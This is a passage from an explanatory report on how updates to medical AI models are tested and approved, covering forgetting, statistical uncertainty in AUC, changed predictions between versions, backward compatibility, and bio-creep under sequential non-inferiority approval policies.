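Another approach is to leave the main network unchanged and add a small trainable module for each new dataset. *CARL-CXR* (Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) did this with two large chest X-ray collections, and forgetting reduced the AUC by only 0.012. Two established methods lost about six and eleven times as much. Updating therefore need not cause losses as large as those in the 2024 experiment, although the overall AUC of 0.74 in *CARL-CXR* was modest.

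How much forgetting matters depends on which patients the model still serves. If a hospital has scrapped an old X-ray machine, poor results on its images harm nobody. If the Bethesda hospital received the version retrained for Boston, its patients would be worse off. Burgon and colleagues suggest that plasticity can take priority when a manufacturer updates a model rarely, using large and varied datasets. They warn that a model updated often, such as the quarterly intensive-care alarm, could behave unpredictably if it adapts too readily to each new group of patients.

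### What the method needs, and what AUC leaves out

DIDSR's *VIGILANT*, free software from the FDA laboratory where Burgon and colleagues work, takes as input the score of every version on every test set. After twenty quarterly updates, there would be 21 versions and 21 test sets, or 441 scores. The scores are easy to compute, but keeping every old version working and every old test set with its labels is harder. Reusing the same test sets also creates a risk that later versions will be fitted to them.

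Retention also depends on the choice of λ. Suppose that a fifth version has an AUC of 0.82 on the most recent earlier test set, then 0.80, 0.76 and 0.60 on successively older ones. Retention is 0.745 with λ = 0, which weights all four sets equally, 0.78 with λ = 0.5, and 0.82 with λ = 2. A manufacturer that chose λ after seeing the scores could therefore make the same model pass or fail a minimum of 0.80, so a change control plan should fix λ in advance. It would be better if the plan also required the score on each set, because an average of 0.78 doesn't show that the model performs badly on the oldest test set.

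Burgon and colleagues kept the disease equally common at every step, so that changes in its frequency could not affect the results. The frequency in real hospitals can be very different. In PadChest, a Spanish collection that Pedersen and colleagues used, only 0.4% of the X-rays showed pneumothorax. If a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 89% of its alarms are correct when half the patients have the disease, but only 3% are correct when 0.4% have it. The AUC can be the same in both settings, so a change in disease frequency may not show up in learning, potential or retention when they are measured with AUC.

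AUC also doesn't measure calibration, and a new version may need a new alarm threshold. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a commercial tuberculosis-screening product on the same 2,708 people in Vietnam. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, which counts as learning of 0.02. But the newer version gave higher scores to almost everyone. At the old threshold, sensitivity rose from 90.4% to 96.4% and specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. A clinic that updated without changing its threshold would have sent 570 more people for laboratory tests and found 17 more cases. The higher AUC brought no measurable benefit at the setting a screening programme would use. When the researchers raised the threshold to restore the old sensitivity, the newer version's specificity was 43.2%, compared with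 45.8% for the old version, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A developer can address much of this by applying the same formulas to sensitivity, specificity and calibration error as well as AUC, the only metric Burgon and colleagues used in their experiments. The developer also needs separate results for different groups of patients. If a retrained pneumothorax model relied more heavily on drains, and most of the new test patients had them, measured learning could be positive even though the model performed worse on untreated patients.

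### Telling a real change from chance

With 300 test patients, an AUC can easily be off by several hundredths. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for its standard error. For an AUC of A, measured in n₁ patients with the disease and n₀ without,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the probability that two random patients with the disease both rank above one without it, and Q₂ the probability that one patient with the disease ranks above two without it. For an AUC of 0.80 and 150 patients in each group, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711, so

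SE = √(14.73 / 22,500) ≈ 0.026

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.85.

If the developer tests the two versions on different patients, both errors count in full. If both versions read the same X-rays, part of the error cancels, because an unusually difficult set of patients lowers both scores. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, gives the standard error of the difference as

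√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two AUC estimates, and is zero for separate patients. With both standard errors near 0.026, the difference has a standard error of about 0.036 on separate patients. On the same patients it falls to 0.026 if r is 0.5, and to 0.016 if r is 0.8.

The next table applies these formulas to the invented example, assuming 300 patients in each test set, no overlap between the sets, and r = 0.5 where both versions read the same images.

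| Quantity | Estimate | Same patients? | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible gain | 0.02 | No | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| Learning | 0.12 | Yes | 0.07 to 0.17 |
| Potential | 0.10 | No | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Loss on earlier patients | 0.06 | Yes | 0.01 to 0.11 |

The visible gain could easily be due to chance, but learning is clearly above zero. Potential is less certain than learning because it always compares two groups of patients, and only an overlap between them can reduce the error. Burgon and colleagues report curves averaged over 25 repetitions. A manufacturer has one new version and one new test set, so its results would be much noisier.

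Detecting a small improvement requires far more than 300 patients. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in AUC from 0.80 to 0.82 when both tests use the same patients. If the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.3, the study needs 2,807 patients with the disease and as many without. At a correlation of 0.8, which is more plausible for successive versions of one model, 909 in each group are enough. If each version is tested on different patients, Hanley and McNeil's formula implies roughly 3,700 in each group for each version.

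Two studies of commercial products show how much it helps to test both versions on the same cases. Among older men with past tuberculosis, Codlin and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) for the old version and 0.72 (0.65 to 0.79) for the new one. The intervals overlap, but the paired comparison gave a p-value below 0.001. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a mammography model on the same 117,709 examinations, including 937 cancers, and confirmed a rise in AUC from 0.908 to 0.928. The newer version gave its highest risk score to more of the cancers that screening had found (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but not to more of those that appeared after a negative screen (44.5%, compared with 45.0%).

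A precise comparison can still mislead if the developer used the same patients to choose the update. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models that differed only in their random starting point varied by up to 0.056 in AUC. A developer who trains many candidates and keeps the highest scorer will therefore tend to pick one that did well on those patients partly by chance. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this happens across five collections of prediction tasks, mostly outside radiology. When a candidate's apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, between 38% and 64% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on data reserved from the start. When the gain was above two points, at most 4% were no better. Running both versions on the same patients does not remove this bias, so the chosen candidate needs a further test on patients who played no part in selecting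 it.

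## Repeated retraining: stable averages and changed answers for individual patients

A new version of a model can pass a fair test on fresh patients and still give many of them a different answer from the old version. Suppose that two versions each classify the same 1,000 patients as sick or healthy. Each version misclassifies 100 patients, but only 40 patients are misclassified by both.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
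|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The old and new versions are both 90% accurate on the same 1,000 patients, so each makes 100 errors. The new version misclassifies 60 patients whom the old one got right and correctly classifies 60 whom the old one got wrong, so 120 patients get a different answer. With the same accuracy, that number could range from 0 to 200, depending on how many errors the two versions share. Like accuracy, AUC doesn't show how many answers changed, because it measures the proportion of patient pairs a model ranks correctly, not which pairs.

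Larsen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their mammography comparison. Among cancers that appeared after a negative screen, 66 received the top score from both versions, 24 from only the old version and 23 from only the new one, so the totals were almost equal (90 and 89). The top score was much more stable for cancers found by screening, where 631 of the 642 that had it from the old version kept it with the new one.

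### How much of the change is chance

Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers, so running the same code twice on the same data can produce two different models. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained several kinds of model 100 times each and measured how much an individual patient's predicted risk varied. The table shows the width of the middle 95% of predictions, in percentage points, for simulated patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%.

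| What changed between retrainings | Logistic regression | Two-layer neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A new sample of 500 patients | 26 | 49 |
| A new sample of 5,000 patients | 8 | 15 |
| Only the random seed, same 500 patients | 0 | 14 |

The average accuracy of the two models differed by less than one percentage point in every row. Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of new data, but with 500 patients the seed's effect was less than a third as large.

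Variation in a patient's predicted risk between retrained models matters most near the decision threshold. In data from a trial of heart attack treatment, where the threshold was a 7% risk of death within 30 days, the network's predictions varied widely for high-risk patients, but their classification rarely changed. A patient whose predicted risk moves between 30% and 50%, for example, stays above the threshold. Miller and Blume measure changes in classification as the share of pairs of retrained models that classify a patient differently. If 70 of 100 models flag a patient and 30 do not, then 70 × 30 = 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, or about 42%.

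Changing the modelling technique can also move patients across a threshold. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five models to 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. A logistic regression and a neural network both had an AUC of 0.84. At a threshold of 2%, the regression had 98% sensitivity and 31% specificity, while the network had 82% and 75%. These figures are probably optimistic because the researchers tested the models on the patients they had used to build them.

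In medical imaging, how much retrained models disagree depends heavily on the task. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each network on each type of image, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. Nearly all the copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but they did not all agree on 1.2% of blood cell images with one network and 50% of breast ultrasounds with another. All the copies also misclassified some images in the same way, so agreement between versions does not show that they are right.

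### Four ways of retraining a diabetes model

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) followed these effects through a series of updates. The study used four public US datasets from continuous glucose monitors, with about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. A logistic regression predicted whether a week would be high-risk, meaning more than three episodes of glucose above 250 mg/dL lasting at least three hours.

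The researchers split each dataset into six batches by date, with each patient in only one batch. They compared not retraining with retraining on all past batches, on the latest batch alone, and on a random subset of past data about the size of one batch. After each phase, they tested the model on the next batch to mimic use in a hospital. They also ran every version on the same 10% of patients.

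A flip occurred whenever two consecutive versions gave different answers for the same patient and week. Self-consistency is the probability that two models, retrained on random resamples of the data, give the same answer. It ranges from 0.5 (chance) to 1. Low self-consistency means high arbitrariness, which is "systematic" if it affects one group of patients more than another. To assess fairness, the researchers compared groups by AUC, by sensitivity (equal opportunity) and by the share of weeks that the model flagged (demographic parity).

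They made these comparisons by sex, age, caregiver's education and household income. The table gives the range of averages across the four.

| Retraining | AUC | AUC gap | Sensitivity gap | Gap in share flagged | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59–0.62 | 0.07–0.11 | 0.16–0.25 | 0.15–0.28 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.13–0.20 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.11 |
| Random subset | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.13–0.17 | 0.13–0.18 | 0.09–0.10 |
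| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.07–0.08 |

Training on all past data gave no better AUC than training on a random subset, but it made individual patients' answers more stable between retrainings. The subset was about the same size as the latest batch, so its higher AUC than the latest batch probably came from its wider mix of patients and dates. None of these models was accurate, and a more accurate model might change its answers less often.

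Bilionis and colleagues write that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups, but their averages don't fully support this. That strategy had the smallest average gaps between the sexes of the four strategies, in both sensitivity (0.13) and share flagged (0.16).

Flip rates between consecutive versions ranged from 0% to 7%. Alternative models from the same phase, with nearly equal performance, disagreed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions. The data can therefore support different answers for the same patient even when the flip rate between releases is low.

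Some groups had less stable predictions than others. The researchers called a patient's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flipped between versions. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% from higher-income ones, and for 4.2% of older and 1.3% of younger patients. The difference between girls (5.2%) and boys (4.2%) is weak evidence that sex affects stability, since it amounts to two or three people in 250.

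Bilionis and colleagues also let the model withhold a prediction when a patient's data looked unlike the training data. This generally made the remaining predictions more accurate and stable, but patients from lower-income households were more likely to go without predictions. Of these patients, 8.4% had no prediction in over 10% of weeks, compared with 5.3% of patients from higher-income households.

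### Measuring compatibility between versions

The flip rate counts both corrections and new errors. In the 1,000-patient example, it is 120/1,000, or 12%. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) defines a negative flip as a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate in the example is 60/1,000, or 6%.

Backward compatibility is the share of formerly correct cases that the new version keeps correct:

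backward compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right = 840/900 ≈ 93%

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) proposed this measure in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, by analogy with software updates that keep older programs working. It needs a decision threshold, which many clinical scores lack. For instance, emergency doctors may admit the highest-risk patients until the beds are full, so the cut-off changes from day to day.

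Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, therefore counted pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without:

rank-based compatibility = pairs both versions rank correctly / pairs the old version ranked correctly

In the paper's small example, 11 patients form 30 such pairs. The old model ranks 26 correctly and the new one 28, but the new model correctly ranks only 25 of the 26 pairs that the old one ranked correctly, so rank-based compatibility is 25/26, or 96%.

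The two AUCs set a minimum. The new version ranks a share 1 − AUC_new of all pairs wrongly, and in the worst case the old version had ranked every one of those pairs correctly. So if the new AUC is at least as high as the old one,

rank-based compatibility ≥ (AUC_old + AUC_new − 1) / AUC_old

If the old and new versions both have an AUC of 0.80, the new one must correctly rank at least 75% (0.60/0.80) of the pairs that the old one ranked correctly. It could reverse the other quarter without any change in AUC.

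The two kinds of compatibility can differ sharply. In the earlier ten-patient example, version 2 halved every predicted risk, which left the order of every pair of patients unchanged, so its rank-based compatibility with version 1 is 100%. But at the 50% threshold, version 2 correctly classifies only five of the eight patients that version 1 classified correctly. Ötles and colleagues suggest backward compatibility for models that send alerts at a threshold and rank-based compatibility for models that help doctors rank patients by risk.

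To test whether developers could improve compatibility, they used intensive-care records from 8,577 patients in MIMIC-III, a public US database. They built an original model of hospital mortality from 1,000 patients and updates from another 5,000, then tested them on the remaining 2,577. Ordinary training, even with 150 candidates, gave an average rank-based compatibility of 0.947. Adding a penalty for reversing correctly ranked pairs raised it to 0.966, a gain of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035). The AUC changed by −0.009 (interval −0.030 to 0.011). This loss is not statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a loss of 0.03, which might fail a non-inferiority test.

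### When consistency helps, and when it preserves errors

Doctors learn from experience where a model is reliable. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has learned to trust a readmission model for elderly patients. An update raises the model's overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts it for them.

In one experiment, online workers played a game about spotting defective boxes with help from an AI. Workers could accept the AI's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or do the task themselves for no gain. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average, and workers profited only by learning which boxes it got wrong. Halfway through 150 rounds, some workers received an updated AI that was right 85% of the time. Their earnings rose if the update added no new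 kinds of error, but if it did, they earned less than they would have with the old AI.

This is reasonable evidence that a new pattern of errors can cancel out a gain in accuracy, but it may not fully apply to hospitals. The workers had no expertise of their own, whereas doctors can check a prediction against the patient. The AI's errors also followed simple rules, such as failing on blue squares. Doctors are unlikely to notice scattered flips near a threshold, because those have no pattern to learn. Ötles and colleagues did not study users.

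Bansal and colleagues also found that ordinary retraining can result in low backward compatibility. When they enlarged the training set for a hospital mortality model from 200 patients to 5,000, AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but backward compatibility was only 0.40. This is an extreme case, because few hospitals would start with a model trained on 200 patients.

Requiring an update to give the same answers as the old version can preserve the old version's mistakes. If the old version made 100 errors in 1,000 cases, an update that corrected 50 of them and added none would change 5% of answers, so a 4% limit on all changed answers would block it. Bansal and colleagues found that penalising only new errors worked better than training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, which also pushed it towards the old one's mistakes.

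Even that penalty can preserve answers that were right for a poor reason. The pneumothorax model that relied partly on recognising chest drains was probably right about many patients who had one. An update that relied less on drains might get some of those patients wrong but detect pneumothorax in more untreated patients. Backward compatibility would fall with each lost correct answer, but the newly detected cases would not raise it.

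### Better on average, worse for a subgroup

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 patients belong to a larger group and 100 to a smaller one, and the old version is 90% accurate in both. An update cuts errors in the larger group from 90 to 60 but raises them in the smaller one from 10 to 20. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, while the error rate in the smaller group doubles.

Real updates have mixed effects on performance gaps between women and men. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.74 million operations in US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and recalibrated each model over the next ten years whenever its overall calibration deteriorated. For readmission, updating brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to about its original size. For pneumonia, updating did not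 affect the accuracy gap, but it improved calibration more for men, who made up 91% of the cases, so the calibration gap in later years was larger than it would have been without updates.

But without updating, the gap had narrowed only because calibration worsened for men. A smaller gap is therefore not necessarily an improvement, so a test report should give each group's results as well as the difference between them.

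Such losses are hard to detect in small groups, as they are in single hospitals. If a subgroup contributed only 50 of the intensive-care alarm's 1,000 test episodes, and the versions disagreed at the same rate, the confidence interval for the change in the alarm's sensitivity in that subgroup would extend about 6 points on either side, so a real loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Even with their large database, Davis and colleagues had too few patients to analyse racial groups other than Black and White.

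Gaps between groups are even harder to measure. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated 2,000 audits that tested whether updating had changed a gap in sensitivity by more than half a percentage point. Each audit covered ten periods, with 1,250 people per period. With a standard method of calculating confidence intervals, 1,919 audits were inconclusive, 78 were correct and 3 were wrong. Another method applied to the same data gave 376 correct answers but 43 wrong ones, including 13 that wrongly declared a smaller gap.

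Chance can also bias the comparison. Even if a model treats two groups equally, a sample will usually show some gap between them. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the original model has no gap and the update creates a 5-point gap, but audits would on average report an increase of only 3 points. Adding more periods of the same size doesn't remove this bias.

### Setting a limit on flips

No single limit would suit every model. Ötles and colleagues say nobody yet knows what counts as a good value of rank-based compatibility. Miller and Blume suggest that consistency may deserve more weight in routine screening, and flexibility more where a model must separate difficult cases.

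A limit on changed answers should depend first on the harm from each kind of new error, which a plain count of flips doesn't measure. With the ADNEX threshold for ovarian tumours, one missed cancer counts as much as nine unneeded operations. An update that avoided 30 unneeded operations would therefore be a net improvement if it missed two more cancers (equivalent to 18 operations), but not if it missed four more (equivalent to 36).

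The limit on changed answers should also allow for chance differences between training runs. A manufacturer can measure these by retraining the current model on its original data with several random seeds and counting how many answers change. If 5% change each time, any retrained version would probably fail a 3% limit, however good the new data. The manufacturer could first reduce this variation, for instance by averaging several models, and then set a stricter limit.

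A strict limit makes sense where doctors have learned to rely on the model for recognisable kinds of patient and the manufacturer cannot easily retrain those doctors. Bansal and colleagues note that frequent updates make such retraining impractical, which would apply to an alarm that changes every quarter.

The test must include enough patients to show that the rate of new errors is within the limit. If a new version makes no new errors among 900 patients whom the old one got right, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a subgroup with only 50 of those patients, it could be nearly 6%.

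## A long series of approvals: how small permitted losses add up

A non-inferiority margin permits a small loss at each update. If the manufacturer of the intensive-care alarm always compares each new version with the one before it, these losses can add up, and after twenty quarterly updates the alarm may be far worse than the original even though every update passed.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, explains how it happens. One trial shows that drug B is non-inferior to drug A, and a later trial shows that drug C is non-inferior to drug B. Nobody has compared C with A, so C may have lost more of A's benefit than either trial would have allowed. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, raises the same concern about coronary stents and heart valves that manufacturers test only against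 the previous generation.

Typical margins in drug trials give limited protection. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins of 174 trials to simulate how often a treatment that passed would be worse than its comparator. The result depends on the share of treatments that are worse before testing. If 69% are, a treatment that passed the median trial would be worse 56% of the time.

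Bio-creep can happen even when every test result is correct, because each loss is within the margin. Testing on more patients therefore does not prevent it. It is a separate problem from the 64% chance of a false approval calculated earlier, which came from incorrect test results.

### Two acceptable updates and a worse model

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied bio-creep in medical AI. They call an update acceptable if it is non-inferior to the older version on every endpoint (each performance measure in the test) and superior on at least one. If m_k is the value of endpoint k and ε_k is its margin, an acceptable update satisfies

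m_k(new) ≥ m_k(old) − ε_k for every k, and m_k(new) > m_k(old) for at least one k

This lets a manufacturer give up a little specificity for better sensitivity, but blocks an update that improves nothing.

Their first simulation used sensitivity and specificity as endpoints, each with a margin of 0.05. Every proposed update lowered one endpoint by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, and the endpoint that fell alternated from one update to the next. The table applies this pattern to an invented model that starts at 0.80 on both.

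| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Update 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 | Acceptable | Unacceptable: worse on both |
| Update 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 | Acceptable | Unacceptable: better on neither |
| Update 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 | Acceptable | Unacceptable: worse on both |

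After two approvals, both endpoints are 0.0125 lower. After eight, they are 0.05 lower, which is the full margin, and after twenty they are down to 0.675. No single update lowered either endpoint by more than half the margin.

A manufacturer could propose updates like these in good faith, and Feng and colleagues give the example of simplifying a model so that it needs fewer inputs. They also warn of worse motives, since manufacturers have sometimes changed products mainly to make it harder for competitors to compare their own products with them.

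### Which version to compare with

Feng and colleagues tested six approval policies. Three are simple: approve every update, never update, or approve any update that is acceptable compared with the latest approved version. A fourth compares every update with the first version instead. The other two, BAC and BABR, compare each update with all previously approved versions and also limit errors across the series.

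The researchers ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives average results after 200 time steps of gradual deterioration, with one proposed update per step.

| Policy | Updates approved | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.787 | 0.788 |
| Compare with the latest version | 8.9 | 0.719 | 0.715 |
| Compare with the first version | 1.2 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
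| BAC | 1.0 | 0.781 | 0.778 |
| BABR | 0.9 | 0.782 | 0.777 |

Feng and colleagues left out the policy of approving everything because it always ended with a useless model. Comparing each update with the latest version lowered both endpoints by about 7 percentage points. The other three policies usually approved one update and then stopped. The invented example would suggest this result, because only its update 1 is acceptable compared with the original.

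Comparing with the first version worked well here but failed in the second simulation, where the proposed models improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of getting worse and ten of getting better. Once the model in use had improved, an update could be worse than it and still beat the first version, so the policy approved some updates that lowered performance. It approved 42 updates on average and ended with a sensitivity of 0.749. Comparing with the latest version led to fewer than three approvals and a sensitivity of 0.801.

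The choice of comparator matters for real products too. Suppose that version 2 of Fibresolve, the lung-scan software, is 3.6 percentage points more sensitive than version 1, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues estimated. With the same 10-point margin, a third version tested only against version 1 could be more than 13 points less sensitive than version 2 and still be within the margin. If the manufacturer instead tested each new version against the one before it, version 4 could be almost 20 points less sensitive than version 2.

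Comparing each update with both the original and the latest version, as FDA recommends, would prevent the worst of both outcomes, but it would not protect improvements made in between. Suppose a major update raises an alarm's performance from 0.80 to 0.90 on both endpoints, and small losses then follow in the alternating pattern above. Each update would be acceptable compared with the latest version, and would also be acceptable compared with the original until almost all of the gain was lost.

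### How the controlled policies work

BAC (bad approval count) requires an update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. In the last example, it would compare each later update with the version that reached 0.90, so the decline would stop after one update.

With ten earlier versions, an update has to pass ten comparisons. BAC makes them in order, from the oldest version to the latest, and stops at the first failure, which statisticians call gate-keeping. Suppose an update is acceptable compared with the first three versions but not the fourth. BAC can approve it only if the update wrongly passes the fourth comparison. If BAC makes each comparison at the 1% level, the chance of this is at most 1%, however many comparisons there are, so it does not have to divide the 1% among them. But an update that deserves approval still has to pass all ten, so each extra comparison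 adds another chance of failing.

BAC must divide its error allowance among updates. In the simulations, it allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps. Each new update uses part of the allowance, which becomes available again once the update's tests fall outside the window. An even split over 15 updates gives each about 0.013. BAC can test an update several times as data accumulate, up to a waiting limit, but all those tests must share that update's part of the allowance.

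If BAC never got its allowance back, the allowance would keep shrinking, and later updates would have almost no chance of approval. The window avoids this, but the guarantee then covers only 15 steps at a time rather than the model's whole life. For an alarm updated every quarter, 15 steps are almost four years. Over the 200 steps of the first simulation, the same limit would permit between two and three bad approvals in total.

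BABR, short for bad approval and benchmark ratios, gives the manufacturer more allowance for real improvements. An approved version becomes a new benchmark if it is better than the previous benchmark on at least one endpoint and no worse on the other. The allowance for bad approvals in a window is

0.2 × (1 + number of new benchmarks)

so one new benchmark doubles it to 0.4. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable compared with each other.

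### The cost of delayed improvements

Strict testing also delays good updates. In the third simulation, the manufacturer retrained a model on a steadily growing dataset, starting with only 20 patients. In the fourth, each proposed update was 4 percentage points better on both endpoints than the version in use. The table shows average sensitivity over the whole run, which is lower when improvements arrive late.

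| Policy | Growing dataset | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every update | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Compare with the latest version | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| BABR | 0.825 | 0.757 |
| BAC | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Never update | 0.574 | 0.682 |

With the growing dataset, BAC's average sensitivity was almost 10 points lower than with automatic approval. Most of that loss came from requiring any test before approval. Comparing each update with the latest version lowered average sensitivity by about 8 points, and BAC's stricter rules lowered it by only another 1.5. The loss was temporary, and every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity above 0.95. A clinical model would usually start with data from far more than 20 patients, so delaying its updates would reduce its sensitivity less.

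In the simulation with large improvements, BAC and BABR also caught up by the end. Feng and colleagues report a 4% difference between the final models under BABR and under comparison with the latest version, but their table gives a sensitivity of 0.802 for both.

These results give good reason to use BAC when updates may be harmful, since its drawbacks are only slightly greater than those of the simple test it replaces. BAC made no bad approvals during gradual deterioration, but with only 50 runs, the true rate could still be up to about 6% of runs. There is also little real-world experience to compare with the simulations, because most medical AI in use is still locked.

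### When the ranking of versions changes

BAC and BABR assume that if one version is better than another now, it will still be better later. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption with proposed updates that were always worse on average than the version in use, while every model's performance rose and fell in a regular cycle.

When all the models rose and fell together, BAC still worked, with only one bad approval in the 50 runs. Both BAC and never updating ended with a specificity of about 0.651, well below the average of 0.712 over the run, because the runs stopped at a low point in the cycle. Error control could not prevent this fall because it deals only with which version is better.

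The researchers then shifted the cycles so that the proposed update was at its best when the current version was at its worst. BAC approved 0.8 updates per run on average and ended with a specificity of 0.632, compared with 0.772 for never updating. Sensitivity was almost the same as specificity in both cases (0.633 and 0.773). The gap between BAC and never updating depends partly on when the runs stopped, because the original model was performing well above its own average at that point. Over the whole run, specificity averaged 0.687 with BAC and 0.711 without updates, though at times the gap was much larger.

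BAC failed because its evidence was out of date. Suppose one version of the intensive-care alarm is better in winter, when many patients have severe influenza, and another is better in summer. A manufacturer that collects test data from October to March will conclude that the winter version is better. If it releases that version in April, patients will have the worse alarm for the next six months. Testing more patients in winter would only make the manufacturer more confident in that choice. Slow reference standards worsen the problem by lengthening the time between collecting the data and releasing the update.

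Feng and colleagues also assumed that a manufacturer would never want to return to an older version, so BAC had no rollback. After approving the wrong update, it could not restore the original when the ranking reversed.

Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either policy. A manufacturer could do this by running its old versions on each quarter's patients, as Burgon and colleagues' method already requires. If version 3 beats version 2 in every quarter, a stable ranking is plausible, although a new treatment or a new kind of patient could still reverse the order. If the order keeps changing, neither policy's error rate means much. Feng and colleagues add that a bad approval is then hard to define, because an update that looks bad one month may look very good the next.

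### Learning how cautious to be

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng proposed learning-to-approve (L2A), a method for deciding which updates to approve when conditions change over time. L2A runs several approval policies at once, from approving everything to approving nothing, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well.

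L2A can also abstain, in which case the model gives no prediction and the patient goes to a doctor or has another test. Each abstention adds a fixed penalty, δ, measured on the same scale as the model's prediction errors. If every available version becomes unreliable, L2A can put more weight on abstaining.

After each period, L2A multiplies each policy's weight by exp(−λ × loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The loss measures how inaccurate the policy's predictions were, and λ sets how fast L2A learns. Suppose two policies start with equal weight and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3. With λ = 1.6, the average value in Feng's simulations, their weights become 0.58 and 0.42 after one period. After five such periods, the better policy has a weight of 0.83.

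The simulations compared L2A with fixed policies in four settings. Repeated significance tests worked well when the patient population was stable, but badly when it changed just after each approval. A more defensive policy, designed for frequent change, had the opposite pattern. A version of L2A that combined 12 policies did about as well as the best fixed policy, or better, in every setting. It abstained more often when the population kept shifting than when it was stable.

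Feng also used intensive-care records from 2009 to 2019 to simulate a developer retraining a hospital mortality model every quarter. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every update gave an average loss of 0.075, compared with about 0.08 for L2A, which gradually learned to approve almost everything. This shows that L2A need not be very conservative, but the simulation is a weak test of safety because retraining on recent data usually helped. The database also shifts patients' dates at random within a year to protect privacy, which would hide any seasonal change in the ranking.

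L2A's mathematical guarantee limits the average loss to δ plus a margin. It holds if no model's expected loss can rise by more than a known amount from one period to the next, and if the developer receives correct labels for a representative sample of patients each period. An abrupt change, such as a new virus, could break the first condition. The second is hard to meet when outcomes take months to observe. In the simulations, Feng set the margin at 60% of δ, so the guarantee allowed an average loss up to 60% higher than the loss from never making a prediction.

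The method would also be awkward to use on a ward. It abstains at random, so whether a patient receives a prediction need not depend on how difficult the case is. Otherwise, it averages the predictions of several model versions, using weights that change over time, which could make it harder for doctors to learn where the model is reliable. It also controls only one measure of loss, so sensitivity could fall while the average loss stays within the limit.

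L2A can therefore protect patients from a bad series of updates, but only if abstaining is safe. A hospital could send a scan to a radiologist when the software abstains. But if the software is an alarm meant to catch what staff miss, an abstention may mean that nobody notices the patient.

FDA and Feng's university began a project on the broader problem in December 2020. FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* lists a 2021 paper on L2A and two later papers from the project, one on continual recalibration and one on reusing a single test dataset.

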